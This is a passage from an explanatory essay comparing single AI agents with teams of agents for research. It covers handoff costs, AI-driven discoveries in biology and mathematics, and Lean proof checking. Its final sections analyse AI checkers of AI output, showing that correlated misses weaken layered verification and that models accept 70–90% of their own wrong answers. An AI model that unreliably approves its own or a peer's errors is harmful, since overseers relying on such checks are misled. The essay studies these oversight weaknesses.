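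The types of error are more informative about handoffs. Single agents failed to use something already established in 16% to 25% of cases, depending on the task or model. Independent agents made this error in 24% of cases and centralised teams in 8%. An orchestrator that compares several reports can apparently recover more information than the handoffs lose. Misunderstandings and conflicts between agents caused errors in 12% of cases in hybrid teams, compared with 2% in centralised teams.

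Kim and colleagues also used their equation to choose the best of the five arrangements for held-out configurations. The choice was correct 87% of the time, compared with 20% expected from choosing at random. The equation explained only about 37% of the variance in success rates, but the choices could still be accurate because predicting which arrangement will do best on a task is easier than predicting how well it will do.

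The held-out configurations came from the same six sets of tasks, so the 87% may not apply to a new kind of work. For each of the three newer models, the equation predicted that the hybrid team would do best, but a centralised or decentralised team did better. Most of the equation's explanatory power comes from just the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, which explained 36% of the variance on their own. The hospital would learn more from trying both arrangements on a few old projects than from applying the equation.

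### The cost of a long context and the cost of a handoff

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, tried to calculate from separate measurements how long a task must be before a team wins. Their "attention tax" is the accuracy an agent loses as its context grows, and their "handoff tax" is the accuracy lost when a new agent starts from a note instead of the full history. If a step fails with probability *ε*, they define its loss as

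*g = −ln(1 − ε)*.

If steps fail independently, we can add their losses instead of multiplying their success probabilities, and a task with a total loss of *G* succeeds with probability *e<sup>−G</sup>*.

A single agent and a team of agents each kept the running balance of a ledger, with one transaction per step. Both systems ran on gpt-oss-20b, a small model from OpenAI. Some transactions, such as the reversal of a deposit made up to twelve steps before, referred to earlier ones only by an identification number. Each step added about 398 tokens to the context. In the team, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote the next agent a note with the balance, any money on hold, and the last twelve transactions.

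The single agent failed more often as its context grew, from 2.7% of steps when the context was below 2,000 tokens to 71% when it was above 36,000.

To measure the handoff tax, Anchan and Sen ran twelve transactions once and the next five twice, first with the full history and then from a note. The agents with notes made fewer errors because their contexts were shorter. After subtracting the expected benefit of a shorter context, they estimated the tax at 0.036 per handoff for notes averaging 183 tokens, which lowers the chance of success by about 3.5%. The tax was 0.077 for notes of 137 tokens and 0.015 for notes of 255.

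#### Working out the crossover

These measurements are enough for a rough calculation. The first agent handles steps 1 to 5 in either arrangement. At step 6, a single agent still has 5 × 398 = 1,990 tokens from the earlier transactions in its context, while a second agent has a note of 183 tokens instead. In short contexts, the loss per step rises by about 0.000008 for each extra token. Each step that the second agent takes therefore saves

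*(1,990 − 183) × 0.000008 ≈ 0.0145*.

The handoff loses 0.036, which takes three steps to recover (3 × 0.0145 = 0.043). By this estimate, the team is better for ledgers of eight transactions or more. Anchan and Sen used the full measured curve instead of a straight line, accounted for which steps they scored, and found the crossover at ten transactions.

They then compared both systems on 100 ledgers at each of three lengths. A ledger counted as a success if every scored step was right and every note carried the balance forward correctly. They did not score percentage-fee transactions, because an error in the balance makes every later fee wrong.

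| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Team, predicted | Team, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

As predicted, the team beat the single agent at all three lengths, and no success rate was more than 9 percentage points from the forecast. But the shortest ledger had 20 transactions, so the experiment didn't test whether a single agent wins below ten. The crossover could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 27 transactions, partly because the data don't rule out a handoff tax of zero. Anchan and Sen also settled the details of their analysis after all the runs had finished, which makes this weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance.

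#### What moves the crossover

A stronger model would probably lose less accuracy in long contexts. If the loss per extra token were a tenth as large and each handoff reduced accuracy by the same amount as before, five-step agents would not be more accurate than a single agent until a ledger had about 50 transactions. Agents that handled 15 transactions each would be more accurate from about 23. Better use of long contexts thus favours a single agent on tasks of a given length, and fewer handoffs on longer tasks.

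How much a long context impairs a model also depends on the task. In a pilot experiment, Anchan and Sen gave the same model arithmetic problems preceded by up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. Its arithmetic did not get measurably worse, but at the greatest length it left out the required answer line a quarter of the time, although the number was usually right. If only wrong numbers count as failures, dividing the context would not have helped in this experiment.

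Handoffs alone can limit success on long tasks. A ledger of 100 transactions needs 19 handoffs, and if each had a 3.6% chance of introducing an error, the success rate would be at most about 50% even if the agents made no other errors. Anchan and Sen contrast this with work by Meyerson and colleagues, who solved a million-step Towers of Hanoi puzzle. Each of their agents made one move and passed on the complete position of the disks, so the handoffs lost essentially no information. Several agents voted on each move to keep errors rare.

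The ledger task is more like the puzzle than like research. Anchan and Sen knew that no transaction would refer back more than twelve steps, so they could tell the agents exactly what to write down. When Ngo objected in 2019 that his impression of Drexler's ideas could not be passed from one service to another, he was thinking of work where nobody could write such an instruction. In the hospital example, nobody could tell the reading agent to note kidney disease, because its relevance becomes clear only when somebody analyses the records.

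Dividing the work can help much more when the division is based on knowledge of the task. Anchan and Sen cite a test by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which models had to follow investors' transactions through long tables of prices. GPT-5 scored 57.0 when it answered several times and took the most common result. It scored 96.5 when experts divided the work by investor, with separate agents to extract and calculate the figures and an ordinary program to coordinate the agents. Teams designed by automated methods gained at most 6.6 points. But the experts' design raised the weaker GPT-4o only from 22.1 to 22.6, because shorter contexts don't help a model that can't do the individual steps.

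None of this strictly requires a second agent. A single agent that replaces its own history with a note every five transactions gets the same short context and incurs the same handoff tax. Tirmazi and colleagues' equivalence between summarising a context and sending a message applies here. The ledger experiment is therefore evidence for clearing the context regularly, whether or not a different agent takes the next steps.

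### When the team mainly repairs syntax

Some teams do better for a reason unrelated to context length. In *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used agents to turn written requirements for an underwater vehicle into formal engineering models. These are precise descriptions of the system's parts and behaviour that software can read. In the team, one agent wrote each model, another checked it, others revised it or recorded which requirement each part came from, and a repair agent fixed whatever failed an automatic check. The single agent had one attempt at each stage.

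The table shows results for the stage in which the system had to define the vocabulary of the engineering models. Wei and colleagues ran each arrangement ten times. The last two columns compare the system's classes (kinds of component) with those in an expert's version, and a score of 1 means a perfect match.

| Language model | Valid syntax, one agent | Valid syntax, team | Match with expert, one agent | Match with expert, team |
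|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 50% | 100% | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-max | 0% | 80% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 0.92 | 0.86 |

The clearest benefit was in syntax. Every file from the single Qwen agent was invalid because it lacked a required declaration at the top, which the team usually added during checking and revision. The effect on meaning was mixed. The DeepSeek team improved significantly at two other stages, extracting concepts and describing behaviour, but the Claude team defined unnecessary classes and matched the expert's version less well than the single agent did.

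The agents at each stage shared one conversation history, so this experiment doesn't show that separate contexts help. The team of agents also had a repair loop and more computation than the single agent. Wei and colleagues did not test a single agent that could run the same checks and correct its own files, which would be a fairer comparison. The hospital might get much of the benefit by giving its one agent a program that rejects badly formed output.

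### What the comparisons leave out

Almost all of these experiments ran copies of the same network. They measure the effect of dividing a context and provide little evidence about specialists with different training, such as a general model that uses a separate network for protein structures. Separate training could matter because copies tend to make the same mistakes. Anchan and Sen illustrate this with a step that fails 5.5% of the time. Suppose that in 12% of cases all the copies get the same result, right or wrong, and otherwise they fail independently. As the number of copies grows, the failure rate of a majority vote falls toward a limit of 0.12 × 5.5%, or about 0.7%. Networks that tend to make different mistakes could have a lower limit.

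Kim and colleagues ran a small test of mixed teams on BrowseComp-Plus, using 13 combinations of stronger and weaker general models. Centralised mixed teams scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up entirely of the stronger model, while decentralised ones scored 2 points higher. Only one combination used models from different companies. None included a specialist trained on scientific data, and adding a weaker generalist to a team is a poor test of what a good specialist would contribute.

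Few of the tasks resemble months of research. The financial questions take an expert 15 to 30 minutes, the multi-step questions have short answers that are already known, and the longest ledger has 100 steps of the same few kinds. Zhu and Cai point out that the tasks are comparatively clean even in the tests researchers use to estimate how long a task AI can complete. A research project can change direction after a surprising result, and it has no answer key. These differences could favour one agent, because it is harder to know what a handoff should include, or several, because they can follow different leads at once.

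At 398 tokens per step, a context window of one million tokens fills up after about 2,500 steps. In a longer project, even a single agent has to work from notes. The practical difference between one agent and several is then who writes the notes, how often, and whether their reader can go back to the original papers and data.

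## What the AI systems that made discoveries in 2025 and 2026 consisted of

The controlled comparisons mostly used tasks with known answers. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems produced new results in biology, mathematics and software engineering. These cases are harder to interpret, because developers usually built one system and reported what it achieved. A successful system may contain seven kinds of agent because the problem requires them, or because its developers happened to build it that way. To find out, someone has to remove a part, give the remaining system the same amount of computing, and compare the results.

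### Co-Scientist and the leukaemia drugs

Google's Co-Scientist does a job much like the first half of the hospital's drug project. A scientist describes a research goal, and the system reads papers and proposes hypotheses, such as approved drugs that might treat a different disease. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe seven kinds of agent, all running on the same general model, Gemini 2.0:

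- The Supervisor is the orchestrator. It manages a queue of tasks and decides how much computing each kind of agent gets.
- The Generation agent searches for papers and writes the first hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate among experts.
- The Reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for errors and novelty, and can split it into assumptions to check separately.
- The Ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs.
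- The Proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, which helps to remove duplicates.
- The Evolution agent writes improved or combined versions of the leading hypotheses. The originals stay in the competition, so a bad revision can't replace a good idea.
- The Meta-review agent summarises criticisms that keep recurring, and the system adds the summary to the other agents' instructions.

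Nothing in this process changes the network's parameters. Any improvement comes from text that passes between copies of Gemini.

The Ranking agent uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each hypothesis starts with 1,200 points and gains or loses some after every comparison. In the standard version, a hypothesis with rating *R<sub>A</sub>* should beat one with rating *R<sub>B</sub>* with probability

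*1 / (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)*,

so a lead of 200 points means a 76% chance of winning. On 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses rose the longer the system ran. But Gemini itself decides each comparison, so a high rating doesn't mean that a hypothesis is true.

For 11 of the goals, biomedical experts ranked Co-Scientist's proposals against those of three single models. Co-Scientist did best, with an average rank of 2.36, but random ranking would have given an average of 2.5. The single models also used less computing. In a separate comparison by Elo rating, two newer reasoning models were competitive with Co-Scientist while using much less computing.

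Gottweis and colleagues also tested what individual components contributed, sometimes using GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. "Telling right from wrong" is the chance that a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Component | What the test measured | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search for the Reflection agent | Novelty score, out of 10, for ideas already in print (should be low) | 6.14 | 2.38 |
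| Web search for the Reflection agent | Telling right from wrong on GPQA | 0.643 | 0.651 |
| Evolution agent | Precision on GPQA | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| Meta-review agent | Telling right from wrong on the team's own test set | 0.521 | 0.597 |
| Meta-review agent | Telling right from wrong on GPQA | 0.629 | 0.634 |

The clearest benefit came from web search, a tool outside the network. Without it, the Reflection agent rated published ideas as fairly new. The other, smaller gains are evidence that steps such as revising and summarising criticism help. A single agent could take these steps in one context, so the tests don't show that they need separate agents.

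#### What the laboratory found

For the drug search, the team limited Co-Scientist to 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, or 78,200 possible pairs. Oncologists reviewed its 30 top-ranked suggestions for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and chose five drugs to test in the laboratory. Three of them (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. It is hard to judge whether three out of five is a good result without a comparison list of drugs that oncologists had chosen unaided.

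The team then asked the system for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence of working against this leukaemia, and gave it no expert feedback. Of the three that experts selected for testing, only KIRA6 had a strong effect. It halved the growth of one type of leukaemia cell at 10 nanomolar, while halving the growth of a control line of non-cancerous cells took 180. But two of the other three types of leukaemia cell needed 870 and 1,750, so a dose high enough to halve their growth would harm the non-cancerous cells more.

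In a study of liver scarring, Co-Scientist suggested three targets for treatment, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue. In two days, it also proposed how certain pieces of DNA spread antibiotic resistance between species of bacteria. Its top hypothesis was that these pieces attach to the tails of various viruses, which matched a finding that a laboratory had made but not yet published. This is a good test of whether a system can reach a correct answer it could not have read, although the people who set the question already knew it had an interesting answer.

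In the leukaemia study, people did little of the reading but made the important choices. A clinician spent less than an hour writing the goal, and reviewing the suggestions took about three hours.

### Robin's ready-made parts

Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers more of a project because it also analyses experimental results. FutureHouse had already released several specialised agents, and made Robin by joining some of them (FutureHouse, 2025). According to *Musing 120*, Crow and Falcon search the literature and write short and long summaries respectively. Finch analyses experimental data. Nature Asia reports that Robin uses two general models, OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7.

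Crow, Falcon and Finch were already separate before Robin was built, so their separation, like the divisions in Conway's compilers, is weak evidence that the task itself requires it.

FutureHouse applied Robin to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, and chose drugs that might do this. Scientists carried out the experiments. Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* lists two successful candidates: ripasudil, which doctors already use for other purposes, and KL001. Robin then proposed measuring gene activity in treated cells, and its analysis pointed to the gene ABCA1 as a possible explanation. Ghareeb (2026), in *Robin*, adds that the validation included primary retinal cells, taken directly from human tissue.

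Finch repeated its analyses several times, and the system combined the conclusions. Human analysts reached the same conclusions from the same raw data, which was a more independent check than the repetition (Clinical Laboratory International, 2026).

The FutureHouse team and some of its critics disagreed about how original the ripasudil idea was. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, the team says that, to its knowledge, nobody had proposed drugs of this kind for the dry form of the disease, and that the idea would have been very hard to find without its agents. The critics called it obvious in retrospect. A fair test would give one agent the same papers and see how often it makes the same suggestion.

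### Tools for one agent, and 950 agents at once

Biomni, the biomedical system that Drexler gave as an example, has hundreds of modules but very few neural networks. Most of the modules are ordinary programs and databases that a language model can use. The review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* treats Biomni mainly as a contribution to how such systems can be built.

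Anthropic used many agents but comparatively few kinds of components. In September 2026 the company announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted for editing genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does.

One agent working at the same speed would have needed about 2.3 years to do the work of 950 agents. Saving that time is a good reason to use many agents, but it is unrelated to how well a single agent can think. A database search is also easier to divide than most research, because an agent can examine one stretch of DNA without knowing what the others have found.

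CNN reported in October 2026 that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, considered the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work there. The Copenhagen team had shared that work with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had said in September that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them. The dispute over credit also concerns what the system consisted of, because if people told the agents where to look, their judgement was part of it.

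### One model and the unit distance problem

The best example of a single network making a discovery comes from geometry. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about

*n<sup>1 + C / log log n</sup>*

pairs, where *C* is a constant. The fraction in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better.

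In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least *n*<sup>1 + *δ*</sup> pairs, where *δ* is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that *δ* can be 0.014. Doubling the number of points therefore multiplies the number of pairs by 2<sup>1.014</sup>, or about 2.02. This is about 1% more than double, and the advantage compounds with each further doubling.

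OpenAI (2026) describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model, which staff were testing on a collection of Erdős problems. The company had not trained it specifically for mathematics, given it software for searching through proof strategies, or aimed it at this particular problem. The result therefore required neither a specialist network nor a designed team of agents.

The proof also bears on Drexler's argument that distant skills have few useful links. Numbers of the form *a + bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1, describe the square grid. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems from algebraic number theory. According to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, Sawin explained that using ever larger pieces of one such system only leads back to Erdős's bound. The model instead kept the scale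 fixed and moved to a richer number system at each step.

Thomas Bloom, an expert on Erdős's problems, listed what a person would have needed to find this proof: serious time spent on the problem, a willingness to bet that Erdős was wrong, the idea of moving to other number systems, and knowledge of a specialised theory about them. Few people had all four. A network that had learned both geometry and number theory could use the link between them without anyone first building an interface. Those fields are much closer to each other than organic chemistry and ancient Greek are, so the proof gives little evidence about links between very distant fields.

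Nine outside mathematicians verified, shortened and explained the proof, and others substantially improved the result within weeks (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

### How Lean checks a proof

AI systems can now write proofs faster than experts can check them. Many of the later discoveries therefore came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs.

In Lean, every mathematical statement is a type, which is a precise description of a kind of object. A proof of the statement is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "*A* implies *B*" is a function that turns any proof of *A* into a proof of *B*. If *f* is such a function and *a* is a proof of *A*, then

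*f(a)* is a proof of *B*.

To check this step, a program only needs to confirm that *f* accepts objects of type *A* and that *a* is one. If someone supplies a proof of a different statement, the types don't match and the program rejects the step. Long proofs use the same small set of rules many times.

Lean's kernel, the program that applies these rules, is small compared with the software that people and AI systems use to find proofs. A model can guess, copy or search at random, and the kernel will still accept only steps that follow from earlier ones. Programmers have also written separate kernels, so a bug in one is unlikely to let a false proof through all of them.

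A long proof consists of lemmas, which are smaller theorems that help to prove the main one. Once the kernel has accepted a lemma, later proofs can use its statement without referring to its proof. The statement is a narrow interface of the kind Parnas recommended. Someone could replace a lemma's proof with a different one, and the proofs that rely on the lemma would still work.

In an extreme example from August 2026, Anthropic's Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so this was not a new discovery. Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days, writing 13 million lines and proving 29,511 theorems along the way. Anthropic explains that each theorem was a "card" in a shared graph that recorded which theorems depended on which. Each card contained the theorem's statement, and its proof was added once the system had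 accepted it.

Such a long proof would be almost worthless without a reliable checker. Suppose each of the 29,511 proofs had a 0.1% chance of containing an error that nobody noticed, independently of the others. The chance that all were correct would be

0.999<sup>29,511</sup> ≈ 1.5 × 10<sup>−13</sup>.

Because the kernel checked every lemma, each became a stable unit like those of Simon's watchmaker Hora.

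People still have to check that each formal statement matches the question mathematicians asked, because Lean's kernel would accept a proof of a slightly different theorem. SiliconANGLE (2026) makes this point about ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026. People also have to look for added axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that OpenAI supplied a list of the main results and the axioms behind them. A mathematician can therefore check the translation into Lean by reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

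### From one model to 10,000 agents

OpenAI found the ten results of August with an internal version of its model Astra. According to the company's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the tokens needed to find all the solutions would have cost customers about $2,000. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model translated each argument into Lean. One network therefore proposed, explained and formalised the proofs, and a separate program checked them.

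Other general models later managed at least one of the ten. According to a commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable both proved in ordinary chat windows that non-sofic groups exist (a question in algebra), so that result did not require special software around the model. But whoever asked them already knew that AI could solve the problem, which gave the later models an advantage.

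Harder problems have often involved more agents. In August 2026, Claude also raised a known lower bound concerning the zeros of the Riemann zeta function from 41.6% to 67.2%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model tried 650 ideas that failed, then coordinated about 60 subagents. The model generated 31 million tokens, far more than one context window can hold, but a single agent working from notes might have found the same improvement more slowly.

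A month later, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The agents proved that a smooth flow can, in a finite time, develop a singularity, a point at which its speed becomes infinite. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* reports that they ran in parallel on a new internal model, that the work cost millions of dollars, and that OpenAI verified the proof in Lean. OpenAI began the work on 1 September and announced the result on 8 September.

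Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on a closely related problem in a very different way. The two mathematicians made slow progress for almost a year, then advanced quickly from mid-August using several AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had benefited from their private drafts, which OpenAI denied. In November the pair announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's. The problem could therefore be solved without ten thousand agents, though using them may have been the fastest way.

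#### The Unique Games Conjecture

In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns sets of rules that each link two variables, such as "*y* is three hours later than *x* on a clock". Under each rule, the value of either variable determines the value of the other. If every rule can hold at once, a solution is easy to find by choosing a value for one variable and using the rules to work out the rest. The conjecture implies that the problem becomes extremely hard if even a few rules must fail. With enough possible values for each variable, it is hard even to tell whether 99% of the rules can hold together or only 1%.

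Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof has a Lean certificate but that apparently no human had yet understood it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for many years, could not read the paper without AI help. The paper introduces a strange new code with a recursive construction, and she had to ask Astra to collect the claims about one component from throughout the text.

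A Lean certificate doesn't record how many agents worked on a proof, so this one is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can achieve but hardly any evidence of their design. Mathematicians who refereed a proof would normally come to understand it while checking it, but Lean's kernel checks a proof without explaining it to anyone.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found in collaboration with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where the zeta function equals zero. Mathematicians use the locations of these zeros to estimate how often prime numbers occur. Understanding AI reports that Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. The code fills 175,187 files, and looking at each one for a minute would take four months without a break.

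A day later, independent mathematicians announced that they had confirmed every step with several Lean proof-checkers. The proof could be wrong only if bugs made all these programs miss the same error. This independent checking was necessary because nobody could have refereed 17 million lines by hand.

The division into files doesn't mean that a different agent wrote each one.

AI may not have been necessary either. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil released a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it.

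### When people supplied the missing step

Researchers at Microsoft tested an AI system without their own participation, which had been one of its parts. Zhao Song and Xinzhi Zhang proved the Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits conjecture of 1995, which states that when a convex body is cut in two, the best flat cut is worse than the best cut of any shape by at most a constant factor, however many dimensions the body has.

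The Russian news report *ИИ помог доказать 31-летнюю математическую гипотезу многомерной геометрии* (2026) describes how several agents explored different directions in parallel, covering more than 100 approaches in all. Song and Zhang dropped the weak ideas and chose which to develop. The agents helped find a promising criterion, but Song and Zhang noticed that they could apply it repeatedly to improve the result each time.

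At first, this left a factor that grew with the iterated logarithm of the number of dimensions. The iterated logarithm is the number of times one must take a logarithm before the result is 1 or less. It grows very slowly, reaching only 5 for a body with 10<sup>80</sup> dimensions (using logarithms to base 2), but it isn't constant. Song and Zhang completed the proof by showing that the total error from all the repetitions is bounded.

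Attempts without people failed, although they used a similar total number of tokens. This comparison of the system with and without people is better evidence than most of these cases provide, but it applies to the models and token budget that Microsoft used. A stronger model might find the recursive step without help, as OpenAI's model found the link between geometry and number theory.

Google DeepMind also combined agents with a human guide. On 2 December 2026 it posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about class groups, which measure how badly unique factorisation fails in a number system. Radar Digital reported that month that a team of agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 did the work, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano. A computer checked the main theorems. Without a run that left out Pagano or used a single agent, there is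 no way to tell which part of this arrangement mattered most.

### Proofs about software

Engineers can use machine-checked proofs too, because the statement "this program never does *X*" is also a theorem. A proof can cover every input of a given kind, while ordinary tests try only some. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. For one library, used with RISC-V chips, Claude proved that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

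Such proofs used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Claude sometimes found that a property was false because the library contained a bug, and had to correct the code before it could prove the property. The same general model therefore wrote both programs and proofs, while the checker remained separate. A proof that a library has no memory errors doesn't show that it calculates the right answer, so people have to decide which properties are worth proving.

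A checker also can't make research original, and adding more agents evidently doesn't guarantee new ideas. In a study of 936 agents in 35 laboratories, only 20% of the agents' papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of human papers.

### What the successful systems had in common

The table compares the main cases. It omits any division inside the networks' weights, because a finished proof or drug candidate doesn't reveal it.

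| Result | Trained networks | Agents | Outside parts, including people | Which parts were necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist's leukaemia drugs | Gemini 2.0 | Seven kinds | Web search, databases, oncologists, laboratory | Search clearly helped; separate agents untested |
| Robin's eye drugs | Two general models | Several, including Crow, Falcon and Finch | Literature databases, scientists, laboratory | Laboratory; separate agents untested |
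| CRISPR-like system | Claude | About 950 | DNA databases; people's role disputed | Many agents necessary for speed |
| Unit distance problem | One general model | No designed team | Nine mathematicians checked the proof | No specialist or team necessary |
| Navier–Stokes equations | One internal OpenAI model | About 10,000 | Lean | Others succeeded with a different arrangement |
| Unique Games Conjecture | OpenAI's, details unclear | Unclear | Lean | Unclear |
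| Riemann hypothesis | Claude | Unclear | Alpöge, several proof-checkers | Proof-checkers, at this length |
| Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits conjecture | Unclear | Several in parallel | Two researchers, Lean | People, at the budget tested |
| A case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture | Gemini 4 | A team | A mathematician, computer checking | Untested |
| Proofs for 123 libraries | Claude | Unclear | Proof checker | Checker, for a machine-checked guarantee |

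A single general model, or copies of it, did most of the reasoning. Robin used two models, both general, and none of the main results clearly depended on a specialist network, although Co-Scientist can use AlphaFold. This fits Shah's expectation better than Drexler's. But most of these projects belonged to companies that sell general models and had an obvious reason to use their own. The projects also concentrated on reading, reasoning and writing proofs, where general models are strongest. A project that depended on predicting protein shapes would probably have needed a specialist network.

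The number of agents ranges from one to about 10,000, without any clear relation to how hard the problem was. Nobody compared the large teams with a single agent on the same budget. Companies also announce successes much more often than failures. The mathematician Terence Tao complained, according to the Free Press Journal, that they rarely disclose the approaches that didn't work, so outsiders can't compare how often teams and single agents fail.

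The separate parts that evidence shows were necessary were almost always outside the network. Co-Scientist misjudged novelty without web search, Microsoft's agents failed without people, and the Riemann proof was too long for anyone to trust without a proof-checker.

The outside parts a project needs depend largely on its field. In mathematics and software, the checker is a program, so a system can propose a lemma, test it and try again thousands of times a day. Tests of the hypotheses from Co-Scientist and Robin took longer because cells had to grow. *The more you automate, the less you see* compares seven AI systems for research. The three that it says propose hypotheses, run experiments and write papers all work in computer science, where an experiment is usually a program.

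## Why parts may stay separate even if one network could do the work

Even if one network could carry out every step of the hospital's drug project as well as any team of specialists, the hospital might still want an outside check on the network's errors, components it can test one at a time, a replacement if a supplier withdraws a model, and control over who sees its patients' records. Better networks would not remove these reasons for keeping parts separate. A separate part could be a laboratory test, a log or a set of passwords instead of another network.

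### How much a second checker helps

If the network makes 1,000 errors over many projects, such as attributing a result to the wrong drug, a checker that misses 10% of them lets 100 through. Adding a second checker that also misses 10% reduces that to 10, but only if the two checkers' misses are unrelated. If both miss the same errors, all 100 remain.

Most pairs of checkers fall between these extremes. Let *p* be the share of errors that each checker misses, and *ρ* the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. It follows from Han's *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) that the share both miss is

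*p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)*.

The table applies this to checkers that each miss 10% of errors. The three middle correlations come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which compared the mistakes language models made when choosing the better of two answers. Choosing between answers differs from finding errors in research, so those three rows are only illustrations.

| Correlation | Errors that both miss, out of 1,000 | Models with roughly this correlation |
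|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | None: unrelated misses |
| 0.07 | 16 | A leading model and a small open one |
| 0.21 | 29 | Five small open models, each with two kinds of prompt |
| 0.56 | 60 | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 |
| 1 | 100 | None: identical misses |

GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, but they shared far more of their errors than the small models did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reported that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent judges, and that their majority vote was no better or only negligibly better than the best single model. If models keep sharing more of their errors as they improve, a second opinion from a rival company's model will catch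 a smaller share of what the first model missed.

A weaker checker with different blind spots might therefore be more useful than a strong one. If two checkers miss shares *p₁* and *p₂*, both miss

*p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))*.

On one of Hossain and colleagues' datasets, the three leading models were wrong about 8% of the time and the small models about 34%. By the formula, two leading models would both be wrong on about 4.8% of questions, while a leading model and a small one would both be wrong on 3.6%. But the mixed pair would disagree on about 35% of questions, compared with 6% for the two leading models, and somebody would have to settle every disagreement.

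Adding more checkers of the same kind soon stops helping. Suppose all models in a family miss the same 6% of errors, and each independently misses 4.3% of the rest. One checker then misses about 10% of all errors, two miss 6.2%, and ten miss 6.0%. Han proves that the miss rate has such a floor whenever some errors get past every checker, and recommends changing the model family or the source of evidence instead of adding checks.

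### A network that checks its own work

A single network can reread its answer in a new context, without the reasoning that led to it. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six small open models that answered questions about medical images. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers as correct. They also judged one another's wrong answers without knowing who had written them. After adjustment for how lenient each model was, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if the answer was its own. A model that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would then accept 70% to 90% of its own.

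Hiding the earlier answer helped little. When the models answered the same questions again without seeing it, they repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it in 79% of cases. A narrower question worked better. The researchers had the model look for one visible difference between two possible answers, such as which lung contains a shadow, without telling it the answers. This overturned 24% of the wrong acceptances, but also 12% of the right ones.

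These models were small, but larger ones have the same weakness. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measured how often models failed to correct errors in their own text that they could correct in someone else's. The rate was 41% for Claude Sonnet 4. Inserting a word such as "But" or "However" after the error made models more likely to correct it. Part of the problem therefore lies in how a model treats its own text, and developers might fix that without adding a second network.

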